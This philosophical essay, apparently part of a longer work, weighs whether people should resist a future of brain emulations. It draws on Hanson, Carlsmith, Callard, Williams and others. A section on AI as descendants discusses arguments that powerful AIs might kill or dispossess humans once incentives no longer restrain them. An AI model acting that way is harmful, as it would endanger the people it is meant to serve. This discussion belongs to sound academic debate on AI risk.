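The case for holding the older man to the gift is still strong, because the peasants need the land and he would be taking back something they were counting on. These reasons don't depend on who he is or on the authority of his younger self.

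People disagree about such authority even when the earlier values did no one any harm. Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, who is now in the care of others and takes real joy in giving her possessions away to neighbours and friends. Her daughter Claire remembers that keeping these things in the family used to matter a great deal to her mother. When Claire reminds her, Ms. Bell tends to make a joke and change the subject. Claire has mixed feelings, and it isn't obvious that she should side with the mother she remembers.

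Extending this case from one life to several generations is harder still. The Russian's older self remembers signing the document and knows why he did it. He had years to argue with his younger self's reasons, and he had benefited from being that young man. Successors would have had no part in the decision. The living also can't claim, as the Russian could at first, to be arranging only their own affairs. They can still give away what belongs to them and make promises to one another about it, so a landowner today could leave a forest to a trust that protects it. The trust would settle what happens to the forest, but it wouldn't give her authority over what later people think of forests.

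People who resist the em future now would be acting on values they still hold, so in one respect they are better placed than the young Russian. He was trying to stop his own mind from changing, and his wife had to enforce wishes he no longer held. People resisting now don't need to show that former values keep their authority, at least until there are successors who want something else.

### Three ways of staying true

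"Staying true to one's values" can mean at least three things: acting on those values for as long as one holds them, trying to protect what one values, or trying to make sure that other people hold the same values.

Suppose a woman thinks everyone should have a weekly day of rest. She can act on this by not working on Sundays. To protect the day of rest itself, she could campaign for a law that gives every em one day off in seven, whether or not the ems want it. To make sure that ems share her view, she could try to have engineers scan only people who value a weekly day of rest. She could achieve either of the last two aims without the other. The law might give a day off to ems who resent it, and the ems made from the people she chose might want a day off but be unable to afford one.

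She can keep her own Sundays free with complete integrity even if she expects that nobody will do so in two hundred years. Only the other two aims give her a reason to interfere with the future.

Hanson allows for people of this kind, who regard themselves as temporary exceptions. *On Evolved Values* predicts that, with enough further evolution, descendants will consciously value having more descendants above all else. Hanson considers this one of the most disturbing predictions he knows. People today have a jumble of habits and desires that happened to serve reproduction in the past. A mind that consciously aimed to reproduce would do better in varied environments. Hanson thinks this holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under almost any system of government, since selection would favour whoever pleased the mob or the ruler in charge of reproduction.

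Hanson accepts that someone may not care about winning this contest, and may be content to achieve her present values with the resources she has. But she must then accept that people like her will make up "a declining fraction of future behavior." For example, someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of her own long-run reproduction does some good but also makes such builders rarer. Hanson asks whether civilisation gains from having more of these acts now and fewer later. That question matters to someone who wants to promote generosity over all of history, but someone who simply wants to be generous can build the bridge without answering it.

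The position is coherent, but it doesn't work for every value. It is much easier to be a temporary exception about leisure or a love of nature than about murder. An abolitionist who lived by her values had to do something about the slaves, because her values were about them. It would have been absurd for her to say that she stayed true to those values by not owning anyone and didn't mind if slavery outlived her. Some people's objections to the em world are like this. A man who thinks that ending a spur is killing won't be satisfied with not making spurs of himself. Acting on that value while he holds it includes protecting spurs, so he has a reason to protect those that will live in the future.

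Trying to make successors hold one's own values is the most ambitious of the three aims. In *Regulating Infinity* (2014), Hanson treats it as a new goal for regulation, preventing preference change. He expects this goal to become more popular as people live longer and values change faster, because older people will share the world with more generations whose values they dislike. He doubts that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

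Shared values may not be the only way to be safe among other people, though people often want them for that reason. *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a session that Hanson gave with Mark Miller, started by observing that values vary a lot, even within one person, and are often hard to determine. Its summary concludes that as values drift, people should find ways to cooperate voluntarily. Neighbours with different religious beliefs, for example, can still agree on where to put a fence. But voluntary cooperation addresses only the concern for safety. A parent who hopes her children will love music usually hopes so because she thinks music is worth loving.

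### Values with no special claim to be right

A person who decides to protect her values may worry that they have no better claim than anyone else's. Discussing this worry in his review at Slate Star Codex, Alexander noted that *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment, and that people have complicated values beyond material security. He admitted that a utilitarian, who judges a world by how well off its inhabitants are, would find it hard to object to a world whose people have been selected to be happy working eighteen hours a day. He considered replying that his values may be provincial and arbitrary but are still his own, and that he would make "any sacrifice of blood or tears" to defend them.

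The first half of this is more reasonable than it sounds, because "arbitrary" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a person would have had other values if she had grown up elsewhere, or that she has no reason for the values she has. A man with an adopted daughter can know that he would have loved a different child if he had adopted that one instead, and still love his daughter no less. Likewise, an anti-realist can accept that all her values could have been different without caring about them any less.

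But if present people's only reason for defending their values is that the values are theirs, ems have an equally good reason for defending the em world. Neither side could then expect its reason to persuade the other, and people who favor resistance will need a further reason if they want to justify it to those affected.

The second half doesn't follow from the first. Alexander doesn't say whose blood would be shed. Many people admire those who give up their own comfort, or even their lives, for a way of living. But most industrial-era people also value peace, consent and the lives of strangers. If they shed other people's blood to preserve leisure and democracy, they would be violating some of their values to protect other values. Staying true to one's values means staying true to all of them, including those that forbid some ways of fighting.

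### Whether people are their values

Hanson's more radical objection is that people are not their values. Everyone existed before adopting their present values and could go on existing without them, so it is a mistake to treat a threat to one's values as a threat to one's existence. He adds that people have little reason to trust how they acquired those values. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he describes a mind as full of material absorbed quickly and carelessly from parents, films and other people. Anyone who knows this should be ready to reconsider nearly all of it.

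Callard replied that people can judge a value only by another value. A woman who keeps buying dresses may notice that they are filling the bedroom, but to decide whether the dresses or the space matters more to her, she has to rely on a value she isn't questioning. Hanson agreed and said that the same is true of beliefs, since people can question only some of them at a time while holding the rest fixed. To test a value, they can look for inconsistencies in their choices across similar cases, or ask what the value would lead to and back away from it if the result is horrible.

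This affects the fidelity argument but doesn't defeat it. Someone has only a weak reason to defend a value she has never examined, because she might drop it after an hour's thought. Her reason is much stronger if she has examined the value and still holds it.

Hanson's *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* argues that most people's values are detailed enough for the situations they are likely to meet, but very vague about everything else. Asked to choose in an unfamiliar situation, people would mostly react to its surface features. The belief that every death matters developed in a world where each mind had one body and one future. It may have no settled meaning for a spur that ends after an hour while the plumber it was copied from carries on with the same memories up to that morning. In that case, someone who holds this belief can't just be true to it. She has to decide how to extend it, and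 two equally sincere people might extend it differently.

The same post asks which of her formative influences a person should embrace and which she should reject as random errors. She could embrace them all or, at the other extreme, see herself as a product of natural selection and reject everything that won't help her descendants to be selected. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a blog post that quotes this passage, takes a position between these extremes. It suggests that people overstate how many things they value for their own sake. The wish to preserve one's identity, for example, may have begun as a means to survival and only later become an end. The author isn't sure, and so resolves to be a little more accepting of uploads that preserve a person imperfectly. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, though a value isn't less of an end because it started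 as a means. Many people first make friends because they need help, and later care about their friends for their own sake.

Even if Hanson is right that people survive a complete change of values, Gandhi still has reason to refuse the pill. He objected that people would die, and they would die whether or not the killer was still Gandhi. If anything, surviving the change makes it worse for him, because he would be the murderer. So the fidelity argument doesn't depend on the idea that people are their values.

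Many people believe that moral traits are central to a person's identity. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols tested this idea in five experiments in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014). In one, participants read about a man who had received a partial brain transplant and judged how far he was still the same person. Depending on the version they read, he had lost his memories, his desires, his ability to recognise objects or his moral conscience, or his mind was unaffected. Participants thought he had changed most when he lost his conscience. Other experiments asked about pills that would permanently alter one trait, and about meeting an old friend after many years. Moral traits again mattered most, ahead of memory, while perception mattered about as little as physical features.

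A later study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), surveyed 248 people who had a relative with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Moral decline best predicted whether a relative no longer seemed to be the same person, and memory loss had no measurable effect. This is stronger evidence than the transplant story because the respondents were describing people they knew.

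*Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, explains part of the pattern. In the first of three studies, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed, and were more likely to see the "true self" in changes for the better. In the second, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in behaviour that fitted their own values. The third described a man called Mark. In one version he believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men, and in another he believes that it is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Liberals and conservatives gave different answers about whether his beliefs or his feelings were the real Mark, depending on which they approved of.

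These studies measure what people think about identity. They can't show whether a man who has lost his conscience really is someone else, just as a survey about whether whales are fish can't settle what whales are. The studies also concern individuals, and applying them to a civilisation is a further step.

The true-self studies also make it risky to use loss of identity as a reason for resistance. If people tend to see a change as a loss of self when they disapprove of it, then saying that the em world would be bad because its inhabitants would no longer be "us" may only restate the speaker's disapproval. Kevin Tobia found a similar asymmetry in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015). Participants were more inclined to say that a man had become a different person when he turned from kind to cruel than when he turned from cruel to kind. The change was equally large in both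 directions, so they can't have been judging only its size.

### Values one does not have yet

Staying true to one's values must allow for some change in them, or nobody could learn to love anything new without disloyalty. Callard explains why in her work on aspiration, which she discussed with Hanson in Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*. By aspiration she means the gradual process of coming to value something new for its own sake, partly through one's own efforts. A student who signs up for a class in classical music may not enjoy the music yet, but she suspects there is something in it she can't hear, and she works at hearing it. Callard distinguishes this from getting oneself to enjoy exercise for the sake of health, which only serves a value one already has.

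Hanson found the idea strange. He said he had mostly heard about changes in values from people who feared them, such as those who worry that machine descendants will drift from human values. When people come to like Paris or mushrooms, he would rather say they have discovered something about what they always liked. Callard thought this was like saying a student who learns a theorem in geometry has discovered that she was always the sort of person who believed it.

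In the conversation about changing values, she describes valuing something as being disposed to believe that it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as grief at losing it. She thinks square dancing is valuable and is glad the world contains it, but she has no interest in doing it, so she doesn't value it in the full sense. An aspiring musician may start with little more than the belief that music is valuable, and acquire the desires and feelings by practising.

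A defender of the fidelity argument can accept all of this. The student moves towards something she already dimly sees as good, whereas the em future asks people to accept what they see as bad. But the line between these cases isn't fixed. Hanson's advice to look at the em world as its residents would is close to the first step of aspiration. A reader who tried it might begin to see what a plumber takes pride in when a day is divided among a hundred copies, and her sense of what she was defending might change. Callard also warns that the effort to aspire can become pathological, as when someone is so determined to love a person or a subject that she keeps trying long after she has stopped making progress.

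There may also be nothing of value to see in the ems' lives. Alexander feared that employers would adjust em minds to keep them focused, and might even control their sense of reward, until the workers could think only about the task. One can try to share a craftsman's pride in his work, but it is much harder to see what one would be aspiring to share with a worker who never has an idle thought.

Callard and Hanson also disagreed about when changing one's values counts as something a person does. Callard compared some changes to taking a pill that removes a belief without anyone having examined it. She thought that changing one's values properly means coming to appreciate more fully what is valuable, and that older values may then fade into the background. Hanson saw no need for this restriction. He thought that a person who knows films change her values and chooses to watch them has chosen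 the change. By the same reasoning, humanity could deliberately adopt the em economy and the values that came with it. Callard's view implies that this would be closer to taking Gandhi's pill, since the change in values would be an effect of the economy and not something people did themselves.

People do make the kind of choice Hanson has in mind. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the examples of having a child and emigrating. Someone fairly indifferent to having children may come to value her child above almost everything else. Research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. People know roughly what will happen and go ahead anyway, and hardly anyone accuses them of betraying themselves. But they expect to keep the values that matter most to them. A pacifist might emigrate to a country where people care more about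 money than she does, but she would think much harder about moving to one where she expected to start enjoying public executions.

Some people's values also allow for revision. Tomasik's definition of goal preservation rules out drift except for changes the agent would approve of given its present goals. A woman who wants to do what is right, but thinks she may be wrong about what that is, would go against her own values if she made them impossible to correct. If her successors gave up one of her convictions because they found a good argument against it, she ought to be pleased, even if she couldn't follow the argument.

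This gives her no reason to welcome a change that came about because employers found some workers cheaper to run. Her openness is a reason not to resist changes that come from argument, but she can still resist those driven by cost. In practice the two are hard to separate. Hanson thinks deliberation played little part in past changes in values, and he also fears that any central power strong enough to protect deliberation might end up freezing values instead. If he is right about the past, a person who would accept only changes that came from argument would have to reject most of the changes she is likely to see.

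She could relax her condition and accept any change she would approve of on reflection, however it began. Many people would approve of the honesty Hanson expects from ems, even if employers had selected for it because it was profitable. They would be much less likely to approve of workers who could no longer think about anything except work.

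## If our ancestors would have rejected us, must we accept descendants we would reject?

Staying true to one's values can be a reason to resist the em future, but it would have given people in the past the same reason to resist the present. A medieval bishop who foresaw half-empty churches, unmarried couples and women judges might have thought civilisation was about to end. Most people today are glad nobody like him prevented these changes.

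Hanson argues roughly as follows. The present would have appalled people in the past, but it is good that they didn't prevent it. People today are in the same position towards descendants who appal them, so they shouldn't prevent those descendants either. We will call this the parity argument.

Hanson made this argument several times in 2023, in conversations that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. He told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that most people would oppose all change if they understood how strange the future is likely to get. If earlier generations had understood this and acted on it, he argued, nobody alive now would be here. Asked whether he was confident that such people are wrong, Hanson said only that he wanted to bet against them.

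In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, Hanson compared attitudes to history with attitudes to the transporter in *Star Trek*, which records where a traveller's atoms are, builds a copy elsewhere and discards the original. He said people who imagine stepping into it are about evenly split on whether the person who comes out will be them, but when they imagine having just stepped out, they have no doubt that the person who went in was them. He thinks people likewise embrace the history that produced them far more readily than the future that will follow them. Callard replied that this makes sense, because people looking back know much more.

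His most dramatic example is the change from foraging to farming. By the usual measures it made individual lives worse, since farmers ate a narrower diet, caught more diseases and lived with more war and slavery. A forager who could compare the two ways of life, but could not foresee the later benefits of farming, would have had good reason to refuse it. The example is a fair reason not to judge a change by its first results. But farmers lived with these harms for around ten thousand years before the later benefits arrived, and a forager who cared about those farmers might have refused even if she had foreseen the benefits.

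### How much would the present have appalled them?

Mowshowitz thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the horror and find much to like in a world with longer lives, less disease and better houses. Hanson asked him to separate increases in power from changes in values, which was a fair request because people might welcome antibiotics even from a society they despised. Mowshowitz replied that most ancient people would also come to endorse most modern values if they thought about them, including the rejection of slavery.

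Hanson then listed changes he thought they would still object to. People no longer worship the old gods, honour the family line or defer to their elders. They talk back to authority, indulge themselves, have more sexual partners and care more about romance than about duty to their families. Many ancient people would also hate how thoroughly humans now command and destroy nature. Mowshowitz answered that most of the old attitudes had a practical purpose. A man who worshipped Apollo to get something in return would happily stop once he learned it didn't work. Hanson thought this was much less plausible for attitudes to marriage, children, war and death, which people mostly don't see as means to anything else.

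We can't bring our ancestors back to see whether they would reject us. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part in these conversations with Hanson, brought up a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato returns and accepts at once that women are men's intellectual equals and that racism is wrong. Aaronson found the speed implausible but thought that Plato might find the modern world ordinary after ten years in it. That wouldn't show that Plato approved of it, because people can also get used to conditions they object to, such as prison.

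In his review at Slate Star Codex, Alexander agrees with Hanson that traditionalist ancestors would be as horrified by the present as some people now are by the em era. But he objects when people infer that they can approve of all future values in advance, since they imagine only slightly more progressive versions of their own. He compares their open-mindedness to that of someone who tolerates everybody except the people he dislikes. He credits Hanson with describing a future that upsets even people who say changing values don't worry them, though he isn't sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself.

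This objection is a serious problem for the general form of the parity argument. If we must accept any descendants because our ancestors would have been horrified by us, we must accept descendants who bring back slavery. Hardly anyone who uses the argument would agree to that, so its defenders need to add a limit and explain why some horrors count and others don't. The choice of examples also matters, because someone who thinks of racial equality as the typical change has picked a case in which she is certain her ancestors were wrong. She may be less certain about Hanson's other examples, such as the treatment of the old or the destruction of nature.

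### Why being glad is a poor test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, denies that people's gladness about their own origins shows anything about how much to control the future. Nearly every creature is glad that the process that made it didn't aim at creatures with different values. Suppose that people today, by some horrible mistake, set in motion a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. Those beings would be glad that nobody had steered the future towards less suffering, but their gladness would give people today no reason to let them come into existence.

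A test that every possible future would pass can't separate good futures from bad ones. Carlsmith adds that people are often glad that history didn't differ in even the smallest way, since they might then never have existed. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be very glad they met without thinking the war that sent them there was good. Similarly, Hanson is right that people today exist because their ancestors failed to prevent change, but this doesn't show that the ancestors should have allowed it.

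Callard offered a better reason for being glad. People gave up the belief that communities must be small and that every man should fight in a war, and in return they got rewards that nobody in the ancient world could have foreseen. If the future holds rewards as large as these, people today probably can't foresee them either. But as Hanson himself pointed out, these changes are gains from a modern point of view, and the ancients might not have seen them that way. The future may also bring losses that are hard to foresee.

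Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make later values more Greek. One traditional answer is yes. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, but perhaps he would change his mind if somebody explained why that is false. In that case, preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

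If the Greeks would approve of our values once they fully understood them, the parity argument has real force. But it only supports leaving room for changes that people today would approve of if they fully understood them.

Hanson can't easily settle for this version, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If so, we have no particular reason to expect the Greeks to approve of the result. Hanson seems to believe that modern values would horrify the Greeks even on reflection, and that people today should take the Greeks as a model when deciding how much to control the future. As Carlsmith points out, people who followed this advice should expect a future that would horrify them even on reflection, and Hanson hasn't explained why that would be good.

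Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much the present would horrify the Greeks. But he grants the point for the sake of argument, and accepts that if the values of future humans would drift until their world was worthless by present standards, people who care about the future have a reason to control it more. He thinks they could do this without making today's opinions permanent, and that creating one person instead of another doesn't brainwash anyone. The idea of such control still makes him uneasy, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to that unease.

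Hanson also makes an argument from fairness. The researcher Katja Grace asked him whether people should try to reduce the risk that their descendants will forget everything that matters now. He answered that this seemed neither feasible nor fair. People today choose what to become, and he saw no reason why their descendants shouldn't do the same. On this reading, anyone who enjoys a freedom should be willing to extend it to those who come later. This argument is less vulnerable to the example of the beings who want suffering, because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about their origins.

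But a fair rule can have limits, and Hanson's own examples suggest some. He described to Callard a grocer who disowns his children for preferring software to the shop the family has run for ten generations. Most people would think the grocer petty. Hanson then asked what heinous crimes the children would have to commit, and keep defending, before their parents rejected them, and he suggested that most parents have such a limit. A rule that lets descendants choose within limits could be equally fair to every generation, but people who accept it could still disagree about whether ems fall within those limits.

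### What realists and anti-realists should conclude

The parity argument may also be about error. People in the past were confident about their values and often wrong, so people today should distrust their own horror at their descendants' values. This version makes most sense if moral realism is true, because it requires a standard other than later people's preferences by which past people were wrong.

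A realist has reason to be humble, since so many confident people have been mistaken. But doubting her own judgement is no reason to trust someone else's. If selection produced the ems' values, she has no special reason to think they are closer to the truth than hers. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson raised the possibility that people may have benefited from past change only by luck. He has since become less relaxed about it. He told The Jim Rutt Show that people might welcome rapid changes in technology and prices, but that rapid change in fundamental values "just looks more scary, at least to an old man."

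Many realists also think that careful enough reflection would reveal moral truths. Carlsmith notes that this makes Hanson's position even harder for them to defend. If these realists are right, a future that would horrify people after full reflection really is horrifying. A realist could reply that some moral truths are beyond anyone alive now, however long they think, and that successors might know them. That may be true, but people today would then have no way to tell successors who had discovered such truths from those who had gone wrong.

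Under anti-realism, however, the Greeks would have made no moral mistake by preventing the modern world if they would have rejected it even after full reflection. People today can still be glad that the Greeks didn't prevent it, much as a chess player can be glad that her opponent missed a winning move without thinking that he ought to have missed it. The parity argument is then right that the two eras are in the same position, but this supports the opposite conclusion. Just as the Greeks would have had a reason to prevent the modern world, people today have a reason to prevent a future that they would reject on reflection.

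Anti-realists who accept this conclusion need to be careful how far they take it. In another essay, Carlsmith discusses an idea he finds in Yudkowsky's work, that value is fragile. If a very powerful agent has almost the right values but lacks one, the world it makes may be worthless. An agent that saw nothing wrong with boredom, for instance, might fill the future with a single perfect experience, repeated forever. Yudkowsky uses this idea to explain why he fears AI. But if no moral facts draw people toward the same values, humans who reflect on their values may also end up with very different ones.

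Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the endless repetition that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Someone who took such differences seriously enough would trust nobody else with the future. She couldn't even trust herself a year from now, since reading a book or falling in love might permanently change her values.

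Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI that cared only about making paperclips. But the view shows what is wrong with resisting successors merely because their considered values would differ from ours. Anyone who did so consistently would have to resist her neighbours too, even though she already shares a world with them and trusts them with a good part of its future. She needs to decide how different the values of ems would have to be to justify resisting them.

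### Judging another era from a distance

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason for holding back. He distinguished between real and notional confrontations between outlooks. A confrontation is real if there is a group of people for whom both outlooks are real options. An outlook is a real option for people if they already hold it or could adopt it and live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. A confrontation is notional if people know about both outlooks but at least one is not a real option. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with those ways of life is only notional.

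According to Williams's *relativism of distance*, words like "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" apply to an outlook only in a real confrontation. In a notional one, people can understand and explain the outlook but have no use for judging it as a whole. If Williams is right, it would have been pointless for an ancient Greek to condemn the modern world, since modern life was not an option for him or anyone he knew.

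This view is much narrower than the idea that every culture is right by its own standards. Williams thought people who meet a culture that practises human sacrifice can reasonably be horrified, because they are seeing a captive deliberately killed. He also thought justice might be an exception to the relativism of distance. Past societies had their own ideas of justice, and modern ideas are partly descended from them, so it may still make sense to call a past society unjust.

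The future is a special case because people today can affect it. Williams thought that people may confront a future society's values only notionally and yet bear some responsibility for them, since they can try to make later generations share their own values or refuse to try. To try with confidence, they would have to be convinced that their values were objective, and he considered that conviction misguided. He concluded that people should stand back from affecting the future, as they should from judging the past, and should not "seal determinate values into future society." He thought they should leave later generations knowledge, the practice of free inquiry, and enough resources for an adequate life, and that they had reason to pass on more to their own children. But if new developments gave them more influence over the outlook of remote generations, he thought they would do better not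 to use it.

It is doubtful that the em future is distant in this sense. When Williams introduced the distinction, he said that what matters above all is whether there is a question to resolve about which life some group will live. Nobody has to decide whether to bring back the samurai, but people do have to decide about the em world if they can still prevent it, and their decision will affect how trillions of minds live. The em outlook might even be a real option for some of these people, because the first ems would remember being the people who went in for a scan. A programmer deciding whether to accept a company's offer to scan her needs to know whether em life would be good or bad, and telling her that the question is idle would not help. Remote descendants of the ems, living thousands of years later by their own clocks, are a much better example of distance.

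Even where the future is distant, Williams's advice leaves some room for resistance. He warned against fixing the values of later people, but someone can decline to build a particular kind of society without fixing its members' values. He also admitted that passing on free inquiry is not neutral, since it requires some forms of life and not others. If employers adjusted em minds until workers could think only about their tasks, as Alexander feared, the em world would lose free inquiry, the legacy Williams most wanted to leave. People could try to prevent that without imposing any other values on their successors.

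The weakest part of his case is the claim that people must believe in objective values before they can confidently shape the future. He didn't require this belief of people who are horrified by human sacrifice. The difference has to come from distance, which is a poor excuse for inaction when people can foresee a particular practice and still prevent it.

### AI as another kind of descendant

Hanson has applied the same reasoning to AI for years. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned that machines more capable than humans might destroy what humans value. In an early reply, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson (2012) replaced "machines" with "descendants" in a passage of theirs and argued that the worry was just as reasonable about descendants. Human capacities have grown at an increasing rate, and values have changed faster when capacities grew faster. If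 this continues, people will increasingly share their lifetimes with younger generations who are more powerful than they are and want different things. Hanson used the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would control everything related to values in order to prevent unwanted change, but he admitted that their approach was one option worth considering.

In his Quillette essay, he accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, by which he means marking out a group as dangerously different and then refusing to trade or negotiate with its members as people do with each other. He attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a general fear of change. In his conversation with Mowshowitz, he complained that people expect far more conformity from AIs than from their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz said he did expect more conformity from AIs and thought this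 was right.

Hanson returned to the subject in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrased them as arguing that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream and sex with contraception. So nobody can predict what AIs will want once they are powerful, and they would kill everyone to achieve most of the things they might want. Minds that feel joy are also rare among possible minds, so the AIs' future would probably contain little of value.

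Hanson objected that this would condemn any descendants whom selection or training had changed, including biological ones. Any small group that calls itself "us" could use the same argument to claim that it must prevent a larger, later "them". Some people had told him that AI is different because it may change faster, or because human desires are less pliable. He replied that human culture will also change values quickly and makes people very pliable. He also doubted that the speed of change should be measured by the calendar rather than by the events that the creatures involved live through.

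Saying that an argument proves too much assumes that its wider conclusion is absurd. But someone who worries about value drift in general may not find it absurd to worry about biological descendants too, and could decide that she should have been worrying about them all along.

A more direct reply is that killing and dispossession are different from cultural change. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob who, unlike his neighbours, is willing to murder. If Bob gains power, the neighbours can fear him and try to control him without being bigots. Hanson answered this kind of objection in Quillette by arguing that incentives, more than altruism, keep people from killing and robbing one another. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property, but they are deterred by the law, social disapproval and the fear that, if they succeeded, they might be the next victims. Hanson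 expects similar incentives to restrain AIs.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes too much for granted here, because these incentives may no longer protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. Workers have a personal interest in the safety of retired people because they expect to retire themselves, but no AI expects to become an elderly human. Hanson's argument is stronger for ems. As Alexander explained at Slate Star Codex, retired ems would run slowly and live on their savings, much as humans would, so any em who hoped to retire would have a reason to protect the property of slow people.

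Other critics reply that AIs' values may differ from human values far more than the values of any two human generations differ from each other. The blogger who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment pointed out that people could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their "descendant" without having any reason to treat it like one, so Hanson would need to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. A reader added that humans have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors. Aaronson told Hanson that accepting AIs as moral equals would be a larger leap than any that people have had to make about race or sex, because for at least ten thousand years only one species on Earth has used language, and all its members share an evolutionary history.

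Hanson answers that AIs will inherit much from people, because companies design them to fill human roles and customers choose the ones that behave well. Carlsmith objects that an AI could fit smoothly into the human economy without having values much like human ones. People also disagree about how much training reveals about what a mind will later want. When Vasco Grilo reposted Hanson's 2025 piece, a reader, Falk Lieder, argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable after all, since evolution gave people a rough way of detecting nourishing food and ice cream triggers it. Erich Grunewald replied that the same argument doesn't work for poetry, chess or monasteries. If Grunewald is right, AIs may be very hard to predict, but so may human descendants, as Hanson claimed.

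Ems would start out with the values of particular people, which avoids much of this dispute and makes the parity argument stronger for them than for other AIs. But the objection about dispossession still applies to them, and to some of the past changes that Hanson relies on. In much of Europe, farmers from elsewhere largely replaced the local foragers. A forager who lost her land to them had a complaint that had nothing to do with their values, and the fact that farming eventually led to antibiotics doesn't resolve it. People who starved because they had no capital when ems took over the economy would have a similar complaint, however human the ems were.

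## Does it matter that digital descendants would like their own lives?

Hanson ends his summary of the em world by claiming that most ems would think it good to be an em. Despite the hard work and the short-lived copies, most would remember plenty of recent leisure and a long record of succeeding against the odds. Anyone who wants to prevent this world has to explain what is wrong with a future that its residents would like.

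The remembered leisure is less reassuring than it sounds, because many copies can remember the same holiday. In his review at Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes an employer who gives one em a holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of that em, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully, yet at any moment 99.9 per cent of the firm's ems are working. The memories are accurate, but adding up all the copies' accounts of their lives would count each holiday a thousand times.

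### What makes a life good for the one who lives it

Parfit set out the main theories of wellbeing in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains much more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them.

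A hedonist would judge ems' lives by how they feel from hour to hour. Hanson expects ems to be happier than people today. But employers would select ems for their output, and for happiness only as far as it made them work better. If a slightly anxious em got more done than a contented one, employers would copy the anxious one.

Desire theorists think people's lives go better when they get what they want, even if they feel nothing as a result. A novelist who wants her books to last gets her wish if people read them after her death. By this standard, ems who want above all to work would do very well. But an em who loves her job might also want an afternoon off, which she could seldom afford on subsistence wages. An em who never wanted the afternoon off would have one less frustrated desire, so on this theory she seems better off.

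An objective-list theorist's verdict depends on which goods are on her list. Ems would have friends, lovers and colleagues, and would be about as good at their jobs as Olympic medallists are at theirs. They would have little leisure, and few would raise children. A theorist who thinks achievement matters most might judge these lives better than most human ones, while one who thinks play and parenthood are central would judge them poor. If the ems disagreed with that low verdict, she would have to explain why they hadn't noticed what they were missing. That would be especially hard with the earliest ems, who could compare their lives with the weekends and forests they remembered from being human.

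### Learning to like what one can get

One possible explanation is that people come to want only what they can have. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't realise that he stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, which he doesn't criticise in the same way.

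The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of wellbeing. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, yet only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent years carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Her employers promoted men to better-paid work but never women, and she didn't protest, because that seemed to be how things were.

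The same criticism probably doesn't apply to ems. Jayamma's wants had shrunk to fit her life, whereas employers in the em world would look for people who already loved hard work and give them more of it. A surgeon who chose surgery over many other options, and loves it, might agree to a scan. Her em would then love surgery for the same reasons she does. It would be odd to call that love adaptive just because an employer later decided to copy her.

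*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele that shows why it matters how someone came to have their values. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her and gives her a mind like Ann's. Both are now equally keen on their work, but most people would say that only Ann's keenness is really her own. An em of Ann would inherit her history as well as her keenness, so selection produces more people like Ann, whereas moulding produces people like Beth.

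Selection does make the ems' contentment less informative. Suppose a firm introduces a fourteen-hour day and, after everyone who hates it has left, asks the remaining staff whether they like it. They may all say yes and be right, but their answers don't show whether a fourteen-hour day suits people in general. Similarly, the ems' contentment would be good evidence that these ems had good lives, but poor evidence that theirs was a good way for people to live.

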